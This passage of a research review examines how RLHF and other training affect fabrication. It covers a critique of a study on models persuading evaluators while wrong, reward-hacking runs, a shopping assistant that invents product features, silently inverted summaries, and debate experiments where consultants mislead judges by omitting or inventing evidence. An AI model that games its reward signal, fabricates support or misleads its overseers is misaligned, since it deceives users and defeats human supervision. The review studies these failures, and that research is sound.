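Wen and colleagues disclosed part of this in an appendix that lists the inputs to each stage of training, where the passage is not among the reward models' inputs. They don't mention the cuts or discuss how the missing text might affect the results. Chandna and colleagues also found that the code shortened about a third of the programming problems, although they would be somewhat surprised if flaws of this kind explained most of the programming result.

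Wen and colleagues found that accuracy rose when they trained the model with the perfect reward, which complicates the claim that the model could not have learned to answer correctly. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model must have found some clue to the correct option, either in the little text it had or in the wording of the options. In that case, the reward models' inability to tell which answers were correct may have mattered more than the shortening of the passages, because it meant that training did not reward the model for using such clues.

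### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. Using essentially the original set-up, they reproduced what Wen and colleagues had found: during training, the reward model's score rose while accuracy slipped. They call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the model being trained earns a higher score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

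They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that can take in 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before choosing an option, instead of choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49%, which is no better than guessing, to 72%, and the score rose too.

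To find out how much of this was due to the full passages, they ran an ablation in which they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts.

| Run | Model | Passages | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | Llama-2-7B | Shortened, and hidden from the reward model | Original | Score rises, accuracy slips |
| Corrected run | Llama-3.1-8B | Full, for both | New | Score rises, accuracy goes from 49% to 72% |
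| Ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | Shortened, and hidden from the reward model | New | Accuracy stays close to guessing, no reward hacking |

The corrected run and the ablation differ only in whether the passages are included, so comparing them gives the clearest result in the critique. The model learns to answer the questions when it and the reward model can both read the passages, but it hardly improves without them.

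But the ablation also counts against part of the critique. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, yet the reward hacking did not return when they removed the text again. The new model or the new prompts must have helped to eliminate it. Chandna and colleagues didn't test the two separately, and argue that the original result looks fragile whichever was responsible.

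The new prompts included a warning to the model that a fact checker would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and that the model would lose credit for unverified ones. The reward model's prompt included an instruction not to trust unverified quotations. These instructions could discourage invented quotations even when the passage is missing. Chandna and colleagues report accuracy, but not how many quotations the model invented in any of the runs.

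Their test also counts reward hacking only when the score rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues mainly claimed that people approved more answers while accuracy stayed about the same, and a model whose accuracy is stuck at 50% can still become more convincing. The ablation therefore doesn't rule out the effect that Wen and colleagues measured, because detecting it requires people to judge the answers.

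Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the task-specific reward model, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. They see no reason why that model would be free of the same problems. Each corrected run took eight high-end processors about three days, and their academic budget limited how many they could do.

The corrected run had no human evaluators, so it gives little evidence of how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. Suppose evaluators still accepted 70% of them, as they did after RLHF in Wen and colleagues' experiment with the general reward model. At 50% accuracy, they would accept 35 wrong answers in every 100 answers. At 72% accuracy, they would accept about 20, even though each wrong answer would be just as persuasive.

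### Wen and colleagues' reply

Chandna and colleagues published a reply from the original team alongside their critique. The reply concerns the original paper's claims that the misleading behaviour was unintended and that the training was realistic.

Wen and colleagues say they deliberately built flaws into the reward models to imitate flawed human supervision. They did not ask the model to deceive people, give it examples of deception to copy, or explicitly reward it for deceiving anyone. They think a flawed reward model differs enough from a real person that the effect on people still counts as unintended. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that others may draw the line elsewhere.

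They reply that the setup is realistic because shortening the input is common in popular training software, and many companies can't afford to train on long texts, even if the largest laboratories can. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to represent raters who have no time to check a long document, and they point out that earlier debate studies also used judges who could not read the whole passage.

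The defence of the reward model has some merit, because raters could realistically never open the source, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would have the same weakness. But Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the debate studies had help, such as an opposing expert or a tool that checked quotations, while the reward models had neither.

The shortened passages are harder to defend on these grounds. Raters' lack of time is no reason to withhold the full passage from the model that has to answer the question. An assistant can face a similar situation when a search returns the wrong document, but its best response would then be to say so, and the experiment required a choice between two options. The authors also present the study as a test of standard practice, and readers could learn of the cuts only by inspecting the public code.

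### Which claims survive

The human results still hold as measurements, because nothing Chandna and colleagues found in the training code changes the evaluators' verdicts. The evaluators judged answers the model actually wrote, with the passage in front of them, and they accepted many more wrong answers from the model after RLHF. Arguments shaped by a reward model that couldn't see the passage also persuaded people who could, at least when those people had only three minutes.

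Wen and colleagues' explanation is much less secure. They describe the training as a standard RLHF pipeline, but the question-answering runs combined a model that mostly lacked the information needed to answer with a reward model that could not check the answers. These conditions are close to the most favourable for fabrication, so the rise of about 24 points should not be used to estimate the size of the effect in ordinary training or in other systems.

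Chandna and colleagues show that accuracy can improve a great deal under RLHF when the model and the reward model have the full text, but they tested only one setting with one reward model. Their critique does not establish that RLHF is harmless under those conditions. They made only exploratory checks of the programming result, which remains largely untested.

The experiment supports a limited claim about fabricated specifics. A model that lacked the relevant text invented support for wrong answers before RLHF, and evaluators' comments suggest that the inventions were more convincing afterwards. This fits the prediction that rewarding answers without checking them favours invented detail. The evidence would be stronger if Wen and colleagues had varied the amount of checking and counted the inventions at each level.

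No one appears to have published a repeat of the human evaluation with full passages. A repeat could give the model the full text and withhold it only from the reward model. This would separate the two problems that Chandna and colleagues identified. It would also resemble a common situation in which the assistant has read the document but the person rating its answer has not.

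## How other kinds of training change the rate of fabrication

Unlike Wen and colleagues, other researchers have counted false or unsupported claims before and after training. They found that some kinds of training increase such claims and others reduce them.

A model can produce fewer false claims by getting more of its claims right, by making fewer claims, or by declining to answer. For long answers,

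false claims per answer = claims per answer × share of claims that are false

A model can therefore become more accurate and still give its readers more false claims, if its answers grow.

### A lower error rate with more false claims

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) saw this happen to a model they trained in the ordinary way for *FLAME*. They trained Meta's Llama-2 70B to imitate human-written answers, then applied *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The model's own ratings of how well each answer followed the request decided which answer in a pair was better. Software then split the trained model's answers to 241 factual requests into *atomic claims*, single factual statements that a checker can test separately.

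| Per answer | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| False claims | 29.0 | 34.6 |
| All claims | 45.7 | 57.5 |
| Share false | 63.5% | 60.2% |

At the old length of 45.7 claims, the lower error rate would have cut false claims from 29.0 to 27.5. But DPO also added 11.8 claims per answer, which meant 7.1 more false ones at an error rate of 60.2%. (Lin and colleagues report error rates of 61.4% and 58.4% because they average over answers instead of pooling all the claims.) A single claim from the newer model is therefore slightly less likely to be false, but a whole answer contains about six more false claims.

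On biographies, the same training raised the error rate from 55.3% to 57.7% and the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0.

### Training on preferences

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is often cited as evidence that RLHF reduces fabrication. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports results on tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain only information from the text supplied. On these tasks, OpenAI's labellers found made-up information in 41% of answers from GPT-3, the model InstructGPT was built from, and in 21% of answers from InstructGPT.

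However, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in two stages, training it first on human-written demonstrations and then with RLHF. Huyen (2023) points out in a guide to RLHF that the model trained only on the demonstrations made things up less often than InstructGPT did. The demonstrations therefore account for the improvement, and RLHF undid part of it. The labellers could have compared each answer with the source, but they may not have compared every detail.

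RLHF had the opposite effect on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The largest model's share of true answers rose from 51.5% after training on the demonstrations to 71.2% after RLHF. This fits the break-even inequality, since these are familiar falsehoods. Telling the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain raised the share to 81.5%, but it also made the model decline more often, and the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 68.9% to 49.4%.

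Liang and colleagues studied a shopping assistant that has a table of product features. Customers see only prices and have to ask about the rest, so they can check almost nothing the assistant says. When the table had no entry for the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. Its admissions that it didn't know fell from 62.3% to 9.7%, so invented claims mainly replaced these admissions. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the model still claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before this training and 67.9% after.

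Liang and colleagues also had a language model label unverified claims of every kind. These claims increased by 55.6% in the shop, but by only 9.4% in a broader set of assistant roles and 4.2% on political questions. The labels are not very reliable, because people given the same labelling task barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.03 to 0.18). Whether an assistant claimed that a phone supports 5G is a much simpler judgment, so the shop figures based on it deserve more weight.

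Each unverified claim made a customer's purchase worse by about as much after RLHF as before. In a regression, it lowered the benefit of the purchase by 0.58 before training and 0.53 after, a difference well within chance. These claims did more harm in total after training because there were more of them, whereas paltering also became nearly twice as harmful per instance.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) examine a related fault, which they distinguish from fabrication because the models suppress or change a source's claims instead of adding new ones. The fault's worst form, *silent inversion*, is still relevant here because a summary that reverses a document's conclusion without warning attributes to the document a claim it doesn't contain, as the altered council quotation did in the bus example.

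The test documents describe a large study whose conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned. On safety-related topics such as health misinformation, Tulu-3 70B, an openly available model, reversed the conclusion without saying so in 6.2% of summaries after training on example answers, and in 46.9% after direct preference optimization (DPO). Visible hedging, which would have warned readers, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

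Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference pairs had ranked faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse answers. They rebuilt the pairs to favour faithful summaries and repeated the DPO stage on a smaller model. The difference in faithfulness between documents the model agreed with and those it disagreed with fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. When they used 328 real posts containing health misinformation, they found two silent inversions in 4,592 responses from seven models, so the 46.9% is not a rate for everyday use.

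### Training on problems with checkable answers

Training on mathematics and programming problems doesn't depend on a rater who can be fooled, but it can still reward fabrication if every problem in the training set has an answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with problems that lacked information needed to solve them. In one, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the integers start at 1, so there were 69 of them and the erased number was 7. The modified version leaves out the starting point, so it has no single answer. A model trained in the standard way invented a count of 18 numbers, which made the rest of its solution look sound. It then carried out the algebra correctly and answered 37.

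The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three models gave it 1% of the time or less after training. The models had trained on solvable problems, where "I don't know" was never rewarded.

Shi, Zhao and Song then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The same Qwen model declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% with standard training. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on primary-school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on 40 competition problems.

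The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because all the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Manual checks also suggested that about 13% of the supposedly unanswerable training problems were faulty, often because they still had an answer, so the new reward sometimes reinforced giving up too soon.

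Training on checkable problems is central to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on six sets of questions that call for long answers. Web searches supported 55.0% of the claims made by DeepSeek-V3 but 44.7% of those made by its reasoning counterpart, R1. The figures for Qwen-2.5-32B and its reasoning counterpart, QwQ-32B, were 51.4% and 38.3%. QwQ made more true claims per answer than Qwen-2.5-32B, so its lower percentage could be partly due to attempting more claims. R1 made fewer true claims than V3, and a larger share of its claims were false. Chen and colleagues suspect that training focused on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy. The models in each pair may also differ in other ways, so this is weaker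 evidence than a before-and-after test of one model.

The same caution applies to a well-known result in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, which describes the company's tests of two reasoning models. One of the tests, PersonQA, is a set of questions about public facts on people. Willison (2025) reproduces the results, which show a hallucination rate of 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 did, 59% compared with 47%.

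If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of them, compared with 8% for o3. Much of the rise in hallucinations would then come from o3 declining to answer less often, but errors would also have risen from 25% to 36% of the questions each model answered. Willison is unsure that the change deserved its headlines and could find no further details of the test.

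### Rewarding factual accuracy

Lin and colleagues found that training a model on more accurate text can lead it to make more false claims. In a pilot study, Llama-2 7B wrote biographies in which 39.1% of the claims were correct, or 55.4% when it was given retrieved documents. The researchers trained the model to imitate the more accurate biographies, then used DPO to make it prefer them to the ones it wrote unaided. When the model wrote without the documents, the DPO stage lowered its accuracy from 35.7% to 23.5% and raised the number of false claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9.

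The better biographies contained facts that the model had never learned. Training it to produce such details apparently taught it to supply them whether or not it knew them. Huyen describes a similar argument by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models learn to make things up by imitating people who know more than they do. When Lin and colleagues instead used pairs of biographies that the model had written unaided, and favoured the more accurate one in each pair, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 41.6%.

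The full method applies this lesson to general requests. It uses the model's own answers as training examples for factual requests, and adds preference pairs based on accuracy to the usual ones. On the 241 factual requests, the resulting model made 25.5 false claims per answer, compared with 34.6 after ordinary training, and slightly more true ones. An automatic judge rated the two models about equally. The new model wrote less about obscure subjects, such as the actor Marianne McAndrew. Training on accuracy pairs alone cut false claims further, to 19.0, but the judge then rated the ordinary model's answers higher.

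Chen and colleagues put accuracy directly into the reward for reinforcement learning. If an answer contains T claims, of which F are true, its reward is

F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This discourages irrelevant answers. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two terms count.

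Suppose the model considers adding one more claim, which has probability p of being true. On average, this raises the accuracy term if

(F + p) / (T + 2) > F / (T + 1)

which simplifies to p > F / (T + 1). With 29 true claims out of 40, the extra claim has to be more than 71% likely to be true. Setting λ at 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 62%, so the model gains by including details it is less sure of.

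Chen and colleagues tested several versions on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | True claims | False claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
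| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The most accurate version was also the least useful, because it padded its answers with true but general statements. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about him, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term solved most of this problem. Also adding a strong reward for detail barely changed the error rate but raised the number of false claims per answer from 10.8 to 17.0.

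Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for accuracy alone can make answers short, because an answer with one safe fact can be perfectly accurate. But the model they trained only for accuracy still made more true claims than the original model. The "+ 1" in the formula may have helped, because it gives a single true claim a score of 0.50 and ten true claims 0.91. The formula does little to encourage "I don't know", because an answer with no claims scores zero on accuracy and detail, the same as an answer in which every claim is false.

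All these counts come from software. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. They acknowledge that a model trained against one checking system could learn that system's quirks, and they used a different version of the checker for the final evaluation to reduce that risk.

Other reward designs address the same side effects. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factuality reward with a length penalty and a general quality score. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards the accuracy of each reasoning step as well as the final answer, so that a model can't earn full reward by reaching a correct answer through false statements.

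Wizwand's leaderboard *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu* lists a commercial-scale comparison from February 2026 of the Chinese model Baichuan-M3 with and without "fact-aware" reinforcement learning. With the training, the rate of refuted claims on a test of health questions fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the rate of uncertain claims fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. The leaderboard doesn't list the number of claims or refusals, so the model may have become more accurate or merely more cautious.

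### The before-and-after results together

| Study | Training signal | Task | Measure | Change | Main difference in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Demonstrations, then RLHF | Tasks with a supplied text | Answers with made-up information | 41% → 21%, but lower still before RLHF | Unclear |
| Liang and colleagues | Immediate user satisfaction | Shopping, feature unknown | Claims that the product has the feature | 20.9% → 84.5% | Declined less |
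| Lin and colleagues | Following instructions | Factual requests | False claims per answer | 29.0 → 34.6 | Made more claims |
| Zahraei and colleagues | General preferences | Summaries on safety topics | Silent inversions | 6.2% → 46.9% | Misreported the source more |
| Shi, Zhao and Song | Correct mathematical answers | Unanswerable word problems | "I don't know" | 30% → 8% | Declined less |
| Shi, Zhao and Song | The same, plus credit for "I don't know" | Unanswerable word problems | "I don't know" | 30% → 85% | Declined more |
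| Lin and colleagues | Following instructions and accuracy | Factual requests | False claims per answer | 27.7 → 25.5 | Fewer errors per claim, despite more claims |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy and relevance | Long factual answers | False claims per answer | 22.1 → 10.8 | Fewer errors per claim, and slightly fewer claims |
| Wizwand | "Fact-aware" reward | Health questions | Refuted claims | 4.68% → 2.45% (without and with) | Unclear |

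The two results from Shi, Zhao and Song are especially informative about cause because the runs used the same model and method and shared 90% of their problems. Refusals went down in one run and up in the other. Whether reinforcement learning pushes models towards invention depends on which answers earn the reward. None of these studies varied how often human raters checked details, so they don't test the break-even prediction about checking.

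### Rates in system cards

AI companies publish their own fabrication rates, usually without saying which stage of training changed them. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives two such rates from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI has since replaced. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, 0.8% of claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of answers contained at least one major error. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being false, an answer with seven claims would contain a false one 5.5% of the time, and an answer with 50 claims 33% of the time.

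Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. This figure is relative, so it could describe a drop from 10% to just under 5% or from 1% to just under 0.5%. Shorter answers could also have contributed to the reduction.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of the questions on one factual test incorrectly and replied that it was unsure on 55.2%. If it answered the rest correctly, 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. In its card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

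Other Anthropic cards describe changes in words rather than figures. Anthropic says hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

GPT-5.2's 0.8% can't be meaningfully compared with Mythos Preview's 12.1%. OpenAI's figure is a share of claims, many of them presumably easy, in answers to everyday prompts, while Anthropic's is a share of questions on a factual test. The companies also choose their own graders, and their rules for scoring "I don't know" affect the result. Even system cards from the same company may not be comparable, since Anthropic redesigned another of its tests for Mythos Preview.

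OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy object that the card offers "barely any details about the evaluation" behind its internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a small difference between two models is due to chance.

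## Debate experiments and the checking of quotations

Some debate experiments gave the judge a reliable way to check one kind of detail, quotations, so they can help show the effect of checking. In a *debate*, two experts argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge. Researchers usually compare it with a *consultancy*, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

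### Why the judge needs a check

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. They gave the debaters the whole passage but hid it from the judge. The passages were science-fiction stories averaging about 6,300 tokens, so general knowledge was little help. In 91% of debates, the judge's starting estimate was between 45% and 55%.

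A judge who can't read the story can't tell a real quotation from an invented one. Suppose the question is whether a spaceship's captain trusted the pilot. One debater quotes a real line from the story, "The captain never trusted the pilot." The other invents the line, "The captain would have trusted the pilot with his life." The honest debater can object that the second line isn't in the story, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the first. The judge can't check either claim in other sources, because the captain exists only in the story.

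In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate the same kind of hidden story. They warn that their results hold only where debaters can present verified evidence. Otherwise, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a plot in which that answer is correct.

### How the checks work

Michael and colleagues let debaters mark part of each turn as certified quotation. The judge saw these words highlighted in yellow and knew they were verbatim. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of certified quotation, and a consultant's limits were twice as high. Each round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story, so the judge still depended on which evidence the debaters or consultant chose.

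Khan and colleagues used software to check quotations:

1. The model puts each quotation between tags.
2. The software converts the quotation and the story to lower case and strips out the punctuation.
3. It searches the story for exactly those words in that order.
4. It labels the quotation "verified" if it finds them and "unverified" if it doesn't.

The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations. If a model left out the tags, the software ignored the quotation, and the judge was supposed to treat it as unverified.

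If the story contains the sentence "The captain never trusted the pilot", the software gives these results:

| Quoted words | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "the captain never trusted the pilot!" | Verified | Capitals and punctuation don't count |
| "The captain never believed the pilot" | Unverified | One word differs, although the meaning is close |
| "The captain trusted the pilot" | Unverified | "Never" is missing from the middle |
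| "trusted the pilot" | Verified | The words are in the story, although the sentence means the opposite |

Stripping punctuation can also hide a change of meaning. "No, help came" and "No help came" become identical, so the software would accept either as a quotation of the other.

In the opening bus example, the software would catch the altered sentence from the council's report and the words attributed to Dr Marwick. It would accept the quotation "attribute the rise to the fare" because those words appear in the report, even though the council wrote "cannot" before them. It would not check the 34% figure or whether Dr Marwick exists, because it checks only quotations.

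The "unverified" label doesn't distinguish inventions from copying mistakes. To estimate how many quotations were invented, Khan and colleagues counted those longer than seven words that shared no sequence of words with the story. This rule excludes most altered quotations, because they share wording with the story, but it also excludes short inventions such as "unusually clear".

### Accuracy with and without an opponent

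Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The judge could question the experts after each round and decided when to stop. A judge who gave probability p to the correct answer, after choosing to continue t times, scored

log₂(p) − 0.05t

Stopping immediately at 50% scored −1. Reaching 90% on the correct answer after continuing twice scored about −0.25. The rule rewards honest probabilities and penalizes long sessions.

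With human experts, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The average judge would therefore have scored better by stopping at 50% than by questioning a consultant, even with certified quotations. The researchers added consultancies partway through the project, when a somewhat different group was taking part. After they adjusted for who was judging, the difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

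Khan and colleagues mainly used GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, as the expert. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model without access to the story chose the most persuasive one. Human judges read three rounds of argument and made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

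| Study | Experts | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models | 76% | 54% |

These comparisons measure the effect of having an opponent, because debaters and consultants both had the quotation check. They don't show how much the check itself helped.

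The results with AI experts are also out of date. In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it argued for the wrong answer and 74% of those where it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. A current model may argue for a wrong answer much more skilfully, so the 80% in the table is a poor guide to how well people would judge its arguments.

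### Changing the evidence and the labels

Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations by using GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge and limiting what the experts could write. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The researchers conclude that experts defending a wrong answer can lie more easily in their own words.

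That is plausible, but removing the quotations also removed the only text from the story that the judge could rely on. The judge may have done worse because it had less evidence, even if the experts lied no more than before. Letting experts quote without a check would have tested more directly whether they invent quotations, but none of the three versions did this.

Another test shows that checking quotations doesn't help if the judge ignores the results. Khan and colleagues took transcripts for 150 questions and, for one debater at a time, either removed the tags or changed "verified" labels to "unverified". With the early instructions, these changes made little difference to the model judge's accuracy, and it accepted unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. The researchers then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider them while reasoning. With these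 new instructions, accuracy was high when the labels discredited quotations from the debater defending the wrong answer, and low when they discredited quotations from the debater defending the right one.

The software checked every tagged quotation, but the effective checking rate in the break-even calculation was close to zero until the judge acted on the results. The revised instructions raised that rate but also made the judge dependent on the labels, so an honest debater who miscopies one word can lose credit for genuine evidence.

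Khan and colleagues also found that debaters optimized for persuasiveness included more verified quotations, whichever model they used. The software labelled the quotations before the copy of the model chose among the 16 arguments, so an "unverified" label could count against an argument. GPT-4-Turbo also used fewer fabricated quotations than GPT-3.5-Turbo or the Claude models of the time. These results fit the prediction that debaters gain less from inventing quotations when a judge sees the result of every check. The evidence is indirect, though, because a debater can include more verified quotations just by quoting more, and a stronger model may copy more accurately whatever the incentives.

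Sixteen of the 21 human judges answered a survey partway through the project, and 13 of them (81%) said they mostly used quotations to decide. These are self-reports, and verified quotations were the only part of the transcript the judges had been given reason to trust. People reading an ordinary chatbot answer have no guarantee that its quotations have been verified, and may treat them differently.

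### Misleading with real quotations

Both teams labelled the causes of the wrong judgments, allowing more than one per case. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors made with human consultants (about 13 of 25) to the judge's failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues attributed 74% of consultancy errors to the same problem. The consultants typically quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have disproved it.

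Michael and colleagues publish an example based on a story called "The Cool War". The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

A human consultant assigned to argue for the wrong answer repeatedly cited a strong quotation for it, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the consultant quoted a report that the Cubans had been arrested, but stopped just before their complaint that they had "been framed by a fat little Russian". The consultant also quoted the moment when Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice, but left out the later scene in which he plants it in a stolen car.

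The judge was suspicious, refused to accept any more uncertified text, and later asked for the story's opening and closing lines. After 11 turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, adding, "I think evidence could be being hidden here". In a debate on the same question, the opponent quoted the planted invoice and the complaint about being framed, and the judge finished 99% sure of the correct answer.

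The problem was what the consultant left out. The consultant didn't need to invent a quotation, so a better text-matching program would not have helped. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a theoretical version of this problem, in which debaters can win with accurate claims that they choose and frame to serve another purpose.

Adding an opponent doesn't always solve the problem either. When two copies of GPT-4 debated the same question, both repeatedly used the line about disturbances near the United States, each to support a different answer. After several rounds, the judge still gave each answer a 50% chance of being correct. Across the AI debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in the human debates.

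Khan and colleagues found that the honest side's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in their debates. In the study by Michael and colleagues, it contributed to 46%. Khan and colleagues also judged that in 26% of their debate errors, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, for instance because it depended on the whole plot. A judge who trusts only quotations is therefore at a disadvantage when no single line states the correct answer.

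The quotation check also didn't stop consultants from becoming more misleading as Khan and colleagues made them more persuasive. The more versions of an argument the consultant could choose from, the less accurate the model judge became, because the consultant's persuasiveness increased more when it argued for wrong answers. In debates, where both sides had genuine quotations, the same kind of selection made the judge more accurate, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from being persuasive.

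### Training debaters to win

These experiments selected among arguments without retraining the models. In 2023, Anthropic trained a version of Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the opposing one. It earned more reward the more strongly a judge model favoured the answer it was arguing for. The judge couldn't read the story, but software labelled the quotations, and Anthropic told the judge to trust only verified ones.

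The debater became better at convincing judge models. Anthropic also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained without the arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement did not come from learning to guess the answers. Debaters could quote without limit, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly the same throughout training.

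Like the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment, this judge scored arguments about a text it couldn't see, but it knew which quotations were real. Training for persuasiveness went along with better judgments rather than worse ones. The experiments also differ in many other ways, including the opposing argument and the judge's training, so comparing them can't show how much the quotation check contributed.

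More recent training experiments have used mathematics, where there is no passage to quote. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model both to solve problems, as the generator, and to argue that the solutions were wrong, as the critic. A weaker model then judged whether the final answer was correct, and its verdict provided the reward.

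The generator trained without a critic learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely tied to the truth as before. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the generator was trained on the correct answers themselves. The critic therefore produced about 45% of the gain in peak accuracy that training on correct answers did. Accuracy also held up better with the critic as training continued.

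The critic could mislead the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A 150-word limit prevented this but left less room for careful explanation. Kenton and colleagues say that, without such limits, training through debate would probably teach models to exploit the judge.

They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques. An invented flaw in a correct proof, like an invented quotation from a hidden story, earns approval if the judge doesn't check it. But a judge that is able and willing to do the work can check a line of algebra without access to another document.

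### Debates about the real world

In the story experiments, judges could not find evidence for themselves and had little reason to prefer either answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead asked 68 people, half with mainstream views of COVID-19 and half sceptics, to judge claims about the disease. The experts were copies of GPT-4o, which received reference sources and had to cite them.

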